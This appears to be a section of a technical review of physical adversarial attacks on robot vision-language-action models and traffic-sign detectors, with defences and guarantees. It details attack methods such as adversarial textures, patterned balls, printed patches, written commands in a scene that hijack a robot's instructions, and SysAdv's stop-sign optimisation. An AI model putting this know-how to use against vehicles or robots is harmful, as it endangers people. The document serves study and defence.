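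*Tex3D* reports that a patch made with one of the 2024 attacks caused failure in 100% of episodes under the original conditions, but in only 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the objects turned.

Tex3D changes the surface colours of the object the robot has to handle. LIBERO's simulator gives no gradients, so the attack redraws the object in a differentiable renderer, with the same pose, camera and light, and inserts it into the simulator's picture. Without adversarial colours, this substitution raises OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The attack is white-box and uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to average over many views during the search.

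Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, leave the robot's own objects alone and add a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm to the workspace. One pattern has to work for different tasks and for two models, π0 and RDT. The attack is black-box, and the pattern has 49,152 colour values, so central differences would require 98,304 test runs per step. Yang and colleagues instead change all the values at once:

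$$\nabla_P L\approx\frac{L(P+c\Delta)-L(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, $c$ is a small step and $\Delta$ is a random list of +1s and -1s, so $\Delta^{-1}$ is the same list. Each estimate needs only two runs but is very noisy, and the search took about a week. The loss rewards failed tasks, movements that stray from their normal path (especially late in the episode) and sudden changes of direction.

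The ball was tested in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, on 13 tasks. The easy version has a clear tabletop, and the hard version adds irrelevant objects and randomizes the lighting and materials. The next table gives failure rates for attacks that were rendered or physically placed in the scene.

| Attack | Victim model | Test | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tex3D, untargeted | OpenVLA | LIBERO | 24.1% | 88.1% |
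| Tex3D, untargeted | OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 4.7% | 76.0% |
| Tex3D, untargeted | π0 | LIBERO | 4.6% | 71.8% |
| Tex3D, untargeted | π0.5 | LIBERO | 2.8% | 69.3% |
| Ball | RDT | RoboTwin, easy | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Ball | RDT | RoboTwin, hard | 66.8% | 98.0% |
| Ball | π0 | RoboTwin, easy | 23.3% | 63.2% |
| Ball | π0 | RoboTwin, hard | 64.3% | 98.2% |
| Ball | RDT | Real robot, 5 tasks | 56.8% | 82.4% |
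| Ball | π0 | Real robot, 5 tasks | 39.8% | 71.6% |
| Printed patch (2026 study) | OpenVLA | Real robot, bottle into pot | 28% | 88% |
| Printed patch (2026 study) | OpenVLA | Real robot, toy between bowls | 42% | 92% |

(The RoboTwin rates are averages of the task-by-task results. The averages that Yang and colleagues print differ from these by up to 2.4 points.)

The evidence for Tex3D is the strongest in simulation, because it includes a suitable comparison. Random noise on the same objects raised the average failure rate to only 31.1% for OpenVLA and to between 6.5% and 10.7% for the other three models, and painting the objects a single colour had a similarly small effect. Textures made on OpenVLA also worked against other models, causing π0 to fail on 34.5% to 44.1% of tasks, depending on the group, and π0.5 on 27.8% to 36.5%.

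Yang and colleagues report no comparison with a plain ball, so part of the adversarial ball's effect may come from the presence of an unfamiliar object. Clutter alone can confuse these models. Going from the easy to the hard version without the adversarial ball raised RDT's failure rate by 26 points and π0's by 41. The ball's effect also depended on how many cameras could see it. The success rate fell by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras had it in view, but by only 14 to 19 when one did.

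On the real robot, the ball kept 81% to 82% of its simulated effect, a figure Yang and colleagues call the "transfer rate". In 2026, Wang and colleagues used a printed patch 18 cm wide, mounted on a stand roughly facing the camera, and ran each task 50 times with and without it. They don't report a test with a plain board either. However, harmless patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by only 16 to 21 points in simulation, while this patch raised it by 60 and 50 points, so the pattern probably accounts for most of the effect.

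*Tex3D* also tested 3D-printed objects on a real robot arm, with 100 trials per task. The textured objects caused failure in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials when the researchers varied the objects' positions. A flat printed patch caused failure in 40.8% to 50.8% of trials, and a version optimised with EOT did so in 49.8% to 56.6%.

Attacks without pasted patches don't reach failure rates of 100%, but they still have a large effect. The evidence for this comes from two simulated studies and a handful of real tasks, with open models and workspaces that the researchers had set up themselves. Patches are also hard to place discreetly because very small ones work less well. In Han and colleagues' white-box tests on the Spatial tasks, a patch covering 1% of the image had a modest effect, while one covering 2% caused failure in 77% of episodes and one covering 5% in 99%.

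### Written commands

Text in the scene can also misdirect a robot, because a model that can read may treat words on a wall or a box as part of its instructions. CHAI, an attack from 2025, uses text in this way. In the jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey of navigation, the attacker types or speaks the harmful instruction, and so needs access to the channel that carries the user's commands. Writing on a box is a scene attack because it requires access only to the box.

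A written command exploits the model's ability to read, which developers want it to have, whereas an optimised pattern exploits how a particular network responds to colours and shapes, and means nothing to a person. The attacker can choose the words without using gradients and reuse them on any model that reads the language and tends to follow instructions. Letters also remain legible across many distances and angles, but a pattern may stop working when the view changes.

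Text also makes it easier to specify an action. Han and colleagues point out that a robot action, unlike an object class, has no visual form, because the image that would lead to it depends on the task and the arm's position. DURA therefore has to search for a suitable picture, whereas the word "stop" already expresses the action. But a person can read the sign and realise something is wrong, unless the command looks like an ordinary notice.

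Some robots are more vulnerable to writing on objects than others. A model that learned to control an arm from demonstrations may ignore such writing if it never changed the task in those demonstrations. The risk is probably greater when a general vision-language model reads the scene and plans in words. A robot can't ignore all text, because it may need to find the jar labelled "salt". It has to treat the label as information about the jar and accept commands only from its user.

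### Training the encoder to ignore patches

Xu and colleagues also propose a defence against patches. They fine-tune the visual encoder so that an image with a patch produces nearly the same embeddings as the image without it. With $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the new one, $v$ for a clean image and $v'$ for the same image with a patch, the training minimises

$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v')-E_0(v)\|^2$$

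The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images unchanged, and the second makes the encoder ignore the patch. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They train the encoder on every patch EDPA produces during its search, including unfinished ones, and restart the search regularly so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern. The new encoder fits into the existing model without changes to the backbone.

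The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates with the new encoder, with the average for the original encoder in the last row.

| Tasks | No patch | Random noise | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.9% | 19.4% | 39.4% | 65.4% | 46.6% |
| Object | 17.3% | 16.0% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 43.9% |
| Goal | 22.8% | 23.0% | 73.9% | 91.6% | 68.3% |
| Long | 49.0% | 50.2% | 91.2% | 97.4% | 86.7% |
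| Average | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 61.4% |
| Average, original encoder | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The defence made random noise almost harmless but lowered performance on clean images by 1.5 points. This is useful because ordinary clutter can also interfere with the robot. Adversarial patches still made the robot fail in most episodes, and the defence hardly helped on the Long tasks. An attacker who obtains the new encoder could also optimise another patch against it.

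Xu and colleagues tested the defence only on OpenVLA, the weakest of their three models, and only with pasted patches. They acknowledge that a patch may cover an important object during training. The encoder then learns to output the embedding of something it cannot see, which could make it less reliable. Textures like those of Tex3D are harder to defend against, because the adversarial pattern is on the object that the robot has to pick up. An encoder can ignore a poster in the background, but it still has to represent this object's position and shape correctly.

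## Whether attacks work outside the laboratory

As a car approaches an altered stop sign, it photographs the sign dozens of times. In 2017, two research groups disagreed about whether a single pattern could fool the car's network throughout the approach.

### The dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that pixel attacks on object detectors do not work outside the laboratory. They used three standard pixel attacks to alter 100 cropped photographs of stop signs so that the detector YOLO would miss the sign. They then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a real sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found the sign in 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres,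 the attack had almost no effect, with figures of 28% and 27%.

That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance also did not always weaken the attacks. Lu and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make patterns against a traffic-sign classifier, then tested those prints on YOLO. YOLO found the sign in 47% of them at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, while its detection rate on clean prints fell from 67% to 30%. The researchers suggest that attacking the classifier produced coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve from further away. They had not optimised any of the attacks for more than one view, and they left open whether someone could make a pattern that works in most views.

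Eykholt and colleagues showed that attacks on classifiers can work from a moving viewpoint. They optimised their patterns over real photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes in cropping and brightness. Their stickers fooled one classifier in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car, and posters that covered the whole sign fooled it in every drive-by test. Stickers made for a second classifier succeeded in 87.5% of frames. However, these classifiers received cropped signs, while Lu's group had tested a detector.

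Lu's group then tested the new signs on standard detectors, using data that Eykholt's team had shared, and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the signs did not fool them. Within two months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though this required large changes. Eykholt's team also extended its method to YOLO.

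### From a printed file to the brakes

Fooling a detector is still several steps away from making a car run a stop sign. When an attacker prints a pattern that hides the sign from the detector, the printer changes some colours and loses fine detail. Wang, Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a high-resolution printer and smooth art paper preserve more of the pattern. Light, weather and blur then alter what the camera records.

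Distance limits how much detail the camera can record. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, a sign 75 cm wide is 75 pixels wide in the image at 10 metres and about 19 at 40 metres. A detail 1 cm wide covers one pixel at 10 metres but only a quarter of a pixel at 40 metres, where the camera blends it with its surroundings.

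The car may also use a different detector from the one the attacker optimised against. Liu and colleagues consider this a greater obstacle than light or viewpoint, which better renderers have largely dealt with.

Next, a tracker combines detections from successive frames. It typically starts tracking an object after $H$ consecutive detections and drops it after $R$ consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give $H = 4$ and $R = 6$ for Apollo, $H = 3$ and $R = 5$ for Autoware.AI, and $H = 4$ and $R = 40$ for a tracker from a research paper. At 20 frames per second, the research tracker keeps tracking a sign for two seconds after the detector loses it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) also found that tracking makes attacks harder, though carefully designed ones still succeeded.

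Finally, the planner has to brake the car in time. A car travelling at speed $v$ and slowing at a constant rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres. If the car is tracking the sign before it gets that close, it can stop, even if the attack hid the sign perfectly until shortly before.

Attacks with the same success rate can have nearly opposite outcomes, depending on which pictures they fail in. In an invented example, a car travelling at 30 mph takes 20 pictures per second. It can detect an ordinary stop sign from 45 metres and must start braking by 15 metres, which gives it 45 pictures. Its tracker needs four detections in a row to register the sign. An attack hides the sign in 36 of the pictures, a success rate of 80%. If the nine failures are the last nine pictures, the tracker registers the sign at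 about 18 metres, and the car can stop. If the attack instead has an independent 20% chance of failing in each picture, four detections in a row occur in only about 5% of approaches, and the car usually runs the sign.

### A simulated car that always stopped

Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that researchers had judged attacks of this kind only by the detector's errors. Wang's team printed full-sized stop signs with three published attacks: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' method) and the later SIB and FTE. They placed the signs at the roadside, filmed them with a phone from the driving lane at 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges.

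They then ran a car in the driving simulator SVL. Each time the simulator reported the stop sign, they randomly kept or discarded the detection according to the measured rate for that distance. The rest of the system consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers for speed and steering. For each attack, the car made ten runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The car never ran a stop sign, although the attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames. The researchers explain that the attacks were weakest at the distance where the car has to brake. At 30 mph, that is about 15 metres from the line, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

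The 71.2% figure is misleading. It is RP2's average success rate over the nine distance ranges on YOLOv2, which never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. YOLOv2's average miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated from the published detection rates, was 66.4%. RP2 therefore added about 5 percentage points, and at 10 to 20 metres YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

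Wang and colleagues identified two faults in how the attacks had used expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier researchers gave every sign size in pixels the same weight. At constant speed, however, a car spends much longer seeing the sign small than large. Since $D=fL/s$, the number of frames in which the sign has a size near $s$ is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right|=\frac{fL}{s^2}$$

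so a size of 40 pixels occurs four times as often as one of 80. The second fault was optimising over an arbitrary range of sizes, including distances at which the car could no longer stop. Their method, SysAdv, corrects the weights and restricts the search to distances between the last braking point and the furthest detection.

The table compares the original attacks with SysAdv. It leaves out speeds at which the simulated car did not reliably stop for a clean sign.

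| Attack and detector | Frames hidden, original | Frames hidden, SysAdv | Signs run, original | Signs run, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% came from a version with an added smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, the rate was zero. Correcting the weights alone raised the average violation rate to 20%, restricting the range alone raised it to 28%, and doing both raised it to about 70%.

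The original attacks' score of zero also depended on hard braking. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared at 35 mph, the car failed to stop at the sign in 20% to 50% of runs under the original FTE attack, depending on the tracker. The attack may not have caused all of those failures, because the car needs 36 metres to stop at that braking rate, and YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only 25% of frames at 35 to 40 metres. A different kind of attack, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%.

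The simulation discards each detection independently. In real video, neighbouring frames look alike, so detections and misses tend to come in runs. A real tracker might therefore start tracking the sign, or lose it, sooner than the simulated one.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the same group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later tested its signs on four cars from 2023 and 2024 that read signs with a camera. To protect the manufacturers, they disclose only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognises stop signs, two recognise speed limits, and one recognises both.

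The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so the attacks had to transfer. They optimised RP2, SIB and FTE against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign and 30 combinations of car and altered sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

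Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three drives. One used RP2, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had used it to fool an unnamed commercial vehicle. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because no code was public. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models attacked in the original papers, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

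Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time and cleared it only after passing its position. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, because the car can store the sign after detecting it for a second or less.

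Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it also resisted all six altered stop signs, and the only car the attacks fooled has memory. The patterns may not have transferred to most of the cars' networks.

To estimate the effect of memory without a car, the researchers divide the distance $d$ over which a car can detect a sign into $n$ ranges, with an attack success rate of $f_i$ in each. If $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a sign, the approach contains $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise it. Hiding a real sign has to work on every chance, while making a false sign appear has to work only once:

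$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

If an attack has five chances to fool the detector and a 50% success rate on each, hiding a sign succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and showing a false one in 96.9%, because hiding has to work all five times and a false sign only once. By this measure, the hiding success rate drops from 56.8% to 6.6% for white-box RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. SIB's false stop signs reach 87.6%, even though they fooled the detector in far fewer frames than its hiding attack did. These figures are rough because the formula treats the chances as independent, and they are not.

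The formula also suggests that the attacks were less likely to succeed in the slow test drives than they would be at higher speeds. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and memorises it in one second, an attack with a 90% success rate at every distance would hide the sign in 79% of approaches at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph.

The vehicle tests covered only attacks that hide signs, not those that create false ones, which appear to be easier. They also measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

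The researchers reported their results to all four manufacturers. Researchers staged every attack in these studies, so the studies provide no evidence about whether anyone has used altered signs maliciously.

### Mapping where a patch works

Testing an attack by driving past a sign repeatedly is slow, and each photograph covers only one viewpoint. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) instead rebuilds a real place from photographs as a 3D Gaussian splat scene and attaches a fixed adversarial patch to an object in it. It then renders the scene from many positions to find the patch's "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds.

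The attacker has optimised the patch from a single view, so the method must infer how the patch would look from other views. It keeps the existing blobs on the object's surface in place and changes only their colour and opacity. It adds smaller blobs for the fine pattern and prevents them from drifting off the surface. Further penalties keep the rest of the scene unchanged.

To check the renders, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. They then rendered the same views and compared the attack success rates on a vision transformer. The last column of the table gives the results for the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image.

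| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, over 45 degrees | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15 degrees | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| Over 3 m, under 15 degrees | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All views | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The pasted patch is badly inaccurate at steep angles because it stays too legible. AdvScene's overall success rate is within a percentage point of the real one, but partly because errors at different distances cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, it considerably overestimates the attack's success rate.

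Yuan and Zhang tested patches in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, with 2,457 rendered views of each. Most patches worked best near the view they were made for and weakened as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way often weakened the attack more than moving it the other way, because a car's camera captures a roadside sign from one side. These scenes are the most relevant to traffic but probably the least reliable, since car cameras usually capture signs from well beyond 3 metres.

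The study also compared ways of optimising a patch, using targeted attacks on classifiers in the single-object scenes. Patches optimised without EOT worked from almost no new views. Strong random changes of rotation, scale and perspective during the search substantially widened the range of views from which a patch worked, but even stronger changes brought no consistent gain. Blur, noise and image compression barely helped on their own. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

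The printability penalty and a limit on the size of the colour changes made little difference, and smoothness helped slightly. Smoothness mattered more for the car camouflage by Liu and colleagues, but they measured success on unfamiliar detectors rather than from unfamiliar views.

AdvScene covers only flat patches in mostly static scenes. It leaves out changes in light and weather, motion blur, printing flaws and altered shapes. It also evaluates only the network's output and does not include a tracker, a second sensor or brakes.

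### What a success rate has to state

A published success rate means little unless the paper defines an attempt. Eykholt and colleagues counted each video frame as an attempt. In the simulated tests, an attempt was one approach to a stop line, and in the vehicle tests it was one drive past a sign. A paper that counts frames should give the rate at each distance, because an average hides where the attack fails. It should also state the camera's frame rate and the car's speed. If it claims an effect on driving, it also needs to give the tracker's rules and the braking limit, and state whether the researchers observed a detection, a dashboard display or a movement of the car.

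For every rate, a paper should also report the matching rate for an unaltered object in the same conditions. Yuan and Zhang subtract one from the other and call the difference "attack gain". For RP2 on YOLOv2, the rate is 71.2% and the attack gain is about 5%. An unoptimised pattern of the same size is another useful control, as the robot trials showed. The paper should also state the confidence threshold, any excluded images, and whether the attacker had access to the tested model.

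The number of independent trials matters more than the number of frames, because hundreds of frames from one drive share the same light, print and route. Wang and colleagues say they cannot calculate statistical significance for single combinations in their vehicle tests, because all three drives always gave the same result. Three drives still give a simple bound on an attack's success rate. An attack that works in 63% of drives would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, so three failures do not show that an attack is harmless.

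## Defences and guarantees

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels. Let $W$ be the network's weights, $J$ its loss and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change in $S$:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\Delta X\in S}J\big(f_W(r(X+\Delta X)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

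In the pixel version, the attacker adds noise to the finished image $r(X)$, and $S$ contains all noise of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. The choice of $S$ matters because training does not prepare the network for changes outside $S$.

### Training on edited images

A scene change that alters every pixel by less than $\epsilon$ is also a pixel attack, so training on pixel noise should help against it. Most scene changes are far larger. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, by Liu and colleagues, describes changes to light and shape that looked natural but changed the brightness of some pixels by 82% of the full range, or about 209 levels, compared with 16 levels for the printed noise of Kurakin and colleagues.

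A classifier can therefore resist all pixel noise up to a set size and still fail when the light changes. The earlier classifier weights four pixels by 3, -2, 1 and -1, so noise of up to 0.05 per pixel can shift its score by at most 0.35. If an image scores 0.4 and any positive score gives the right answer, no such noise can cause an error. Dimming the lamp so that all four pixels drop by 0.5 lowers the score to -0.1, which does cause an error.

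Liu and colleagues argue that defences built for pixel limits do not generalise beyond them, but they did not test a network trained on pixel noise. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the patterned ball, provide some indirect evidence in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. They trained networks on images with adversarial rectangles pasted in, a method called DOA, and then attacked the networks in simulated 3D scenes.

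Patterned glasses, optimised over many camera angles, made the DOA-trained face recognition network mistake the wearer for a chosen person in 89.89% of cases, so the training gave little or no protection. The training also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 88.86% to 79.55%. Glasses optimised without averaging over views succeeded in 95.50% of cases, so the change of view does not explain this failure. However, DOA training cut the success rate of patches on the surface of scanned objects from 96.19% to 7.30%. Training on edited images can thus protect against a scene attack, but perhaps only if the attack resembles the training examples. These networks trained on large changes to a small area, so the results are only a rough guide to training on faint noise.

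### Training on adversarial light

Liu and colleagues added 100 rendered images of oranges in adversarial light to the training data from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The renders made up about 0.2% of the data. They updated the lighting on every pass through the data because the network gradually learned to cope with it. Each search for new lighting ended when the network failed or after 30 rounds, to avoid extreme results such as turning the lights off.

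Networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone recognised 4.6% of the 500 photographs of real oranges under projected light. Adding 100 renders in random light to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and using adversarial light instead raised it to 65.8%. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, so the extra renders did not clearly reduce accuracy.

More than half of the gain came without any adversarial search. The study did not train a network on rendered oranges in normal light for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the additional oranges. Every test photograph showed an orange, so a network that had only become more likely to answer "orange" would also have scored higher. Still, the networks improved on real photographs after training on renders, and few studies of scene attacks have tested for such an improvement.

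### Training on bad viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues had already tried training a classifier on renders of objects in poses that cause misclassification. According to Ruan and colleagues, this made the classifier more robust only on objects it had seen in training. They designed viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) to improve robustness on new objects as well.

VIAT needs varied viewpoints that fool the network. ViewFool learns a single cluster of them for each object, but a network may fail from above and also from behind. Ruan and colleagues therefore use a search called GMVFool, which learns several clusters at once. With a faster kind of NeRF, it runs 160 times as fast as ViewFool. Repeating the search for every object in every round would still take too long, so VIAT updates the viewpoints for only some objects in each category. It also shares viewpoints between objects in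 a category, because objects of the same kind, such as sofas, tend to fool the network from similar angles. Ordinary ImageNet photographs make up the rest of each training batch.

The training objects were 1,000 synthetic 3D models in 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives classification accuracy on ordinary photographs and on viewpoints from the two searches.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, ViewFool | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, ViewFool | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
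|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.28% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 25.70% | 29.10% |
| Added natural viewpoints | 85.76% | 16.52% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 43.32% | 46.48% |
| Added random viewpoints | 85.82% | 34.80% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 62.03% | 67.34% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.66% | 55.12% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 79.53% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.84% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 82.81% | 83.13% |

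Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most about a third of a percentage point, and for ResNet-50 it rose slightly. Random viewpoints again produced a large part of the gain, but for ResNet-50 the adversarial search added about 25 points more. Replacing ViewFool with GMVFool made a difference of only 1 to 5 points.

Even after this training, ResNet-50 misclassified about 40% of the adversarial views and the transformer about 17%. Most of the extra work comes before deployment, since the method requires pictures of each training object from many sides, a NeRF of each object, and repeated searches for adversarial views. The trained classifier runs as fast as before.

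### Guarantees from random noise

Neither kind of training guarantees that a stronger, untried attack will fail. Randomised smoothing provides that guarantee for a limited set of changes. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and outputs the most common answer. The original method adds random noise to the pixels. Ruan and colleagues describe two later methods, DeformRS for images and 3DeformRS for point clouds, that add it to the parameters of a deformation instead.

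Taking a vote over randomly rotated copies of an input can guarantee that a small rotation won't change the prediction. Suppose the defender turns a point cloud about its vertical axis by uniformly random angles between -20 and 20 degrees, and the network classifies 90% of the copies as "chair". If an attacker first turns the cloud by 10 degrees, the copies will be at angles between -10 and 30 degrees from the original, which overlaps three quarters of the old range. At most a quarter of the votes can change, so "chair" keeps at least 65% and still wins, however the network classifies the copies at the new angles.

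Noise from a normal distribution works in a similar way. Let $\sigma$ be its standard deviation, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. If $\sigma$ is 10 degrees and $p_A$ is at least 0.9, then $p_B$ is at most 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is -1.28, $R=5\times2.56=12.8$ degrees. No rotation of the cloud by less than 12.8 degrees in either direction can change the answer. After a rotation of 5 degrees, the class would still get at least 78% of the votes, whatever the network. At 12.8 degrees its share could fall to half,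 and beyond that another class might win.

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ from samples. If the defender has picked the class in advance and 66 random copies all receive it, $p_A$ is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. Certifying a much wider range takes far more samples. Even if 10,000 copies all received the class, $R$ would rise to only about 32 degrees. Larger random rotations would also widen the range if $p_A$ stayed the same, but they usually lower $p_A$.

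The guarantee has several conditions:

- The attacker changes only the rotation about that axis. If the attacker also moves one point, the guarantee no longer applies.
- The system outputs the vote, not the answer of the original network.
- The answer stays the same, which is of no use if it was wrong to begin with.

The calculation is also for a recorded point cloud, which software can rotate exactly. Turning a real chair in front of a LiDAR exposes new surfaces and hides others, so the new scan is not a rotated copy of the old one.

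### Why camera motion is harder to certify

A photograph does not contain enough information to show how the scene would look from a new position. When the camera moves, nearby objects shift further across the image than distant ones, and hidden surfaces come into view. The defender therefore can't produce the noisy copies from the photograph alone.

ViewRS, by Ruan and colleagues, adds noise to six camera parameters and renders each new view from a NeRF of the object. They compare classifiers by their average certified radius, estimated from random samples. The certificate applies only to the NeRF's renders, so it doesn't cover differences between a render and what a real camera would record, such as a changed reflection or a passing pedestrian. ViewRS also needs a NeRF of the object in advance, which a car wouldn't have for an unfamiliar lorry. It is therefore more useful for comparing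 classifiers before deployment than for protecting one on the road.

A single radius for six parameters is also hard to interpret. It measures the combined size of all the changes, so rotations and shifts need a common scale. If all the parameters were angles and the radius were 12.8 degrees, the camera could turn by 12.8 degrees about one axis, but only by 7.4 degrees about each of three axes at once. The average radius also doesn't show whether some views have no guaranteed range.

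### Moving the camera to check

A robot that can move its camera doesn't have to rely on one view. REIN-EAD, a defence by Yang and colleagues, takes up to 16 views before it gives a final answer. After each view, a perception network updates its summary of the scene and its current answer. A small policy network uses that summary to choose how far to turn the camera sideways and up or down.

The policy learns by trial and error. With $J_t$ for the loss after view $t$, it receives the reward

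$$r_t=J_{t-1}-\gamma J_t$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.95 in the face experiments. If two further views lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.2 and then to 0.3, the rewards are 0.86 and about 0.92. When the training discounts later rewards by the same factor, everything cancels except the first and last losses. The policy can therefore accept an unhelpful view on the way to a good one. An earlier version, EAD, chose each view for its immediate benefit and often went back to angles it had already tried.

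All the tests were simulated. In the face recognition tests, the adversarial glasses covered 8% of the image, and the camera could turn only about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down, so that it could not simply hide the pattern. With the defence, glasses optimised over many angles made the wearer pass for the chosen person in 7.37% of cases, compared with 89% or 98% without it (the paper's tables give different figures). In CARLA, a patch on a car's side lowered an undefended detector's average precision from 80.97% to between 28% and 39%, depending on the attack. With REIN-EAD, average precision was 83.15% without a patch and about 82% to 83% with one.

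Extra views alone do not explain these results. When a network without the defence averaged over random views, the strongest attack on faces succeeded in 76.77% of cases. Adding the perception network that combines the views reduced this to 30.77%, and adding the learned policy reduced it to 11.34%. Planning over more steps did not lower the rate further (12.77%), but then training on stronger adversarial patches cut it to 7.37%.

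The patches left much of each object uncovered, so another view had a good chance of showing something useful. Camouflage that covers a whole car would be a harder test. Larger patterns also weakened the defence. The attack that prevents recognition succeeded in 13.54% of cases when the glasses covered 8% of the image, and in 34.02% when they covered 12%.

### Attackers who know the defence

A fair test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises against the defended system. Some defences include steps with no useful gradient, such as cutting out a suspicious region. Attackers commonly get round this by running the defence normally but computing the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this approximation to break many earlier defences.

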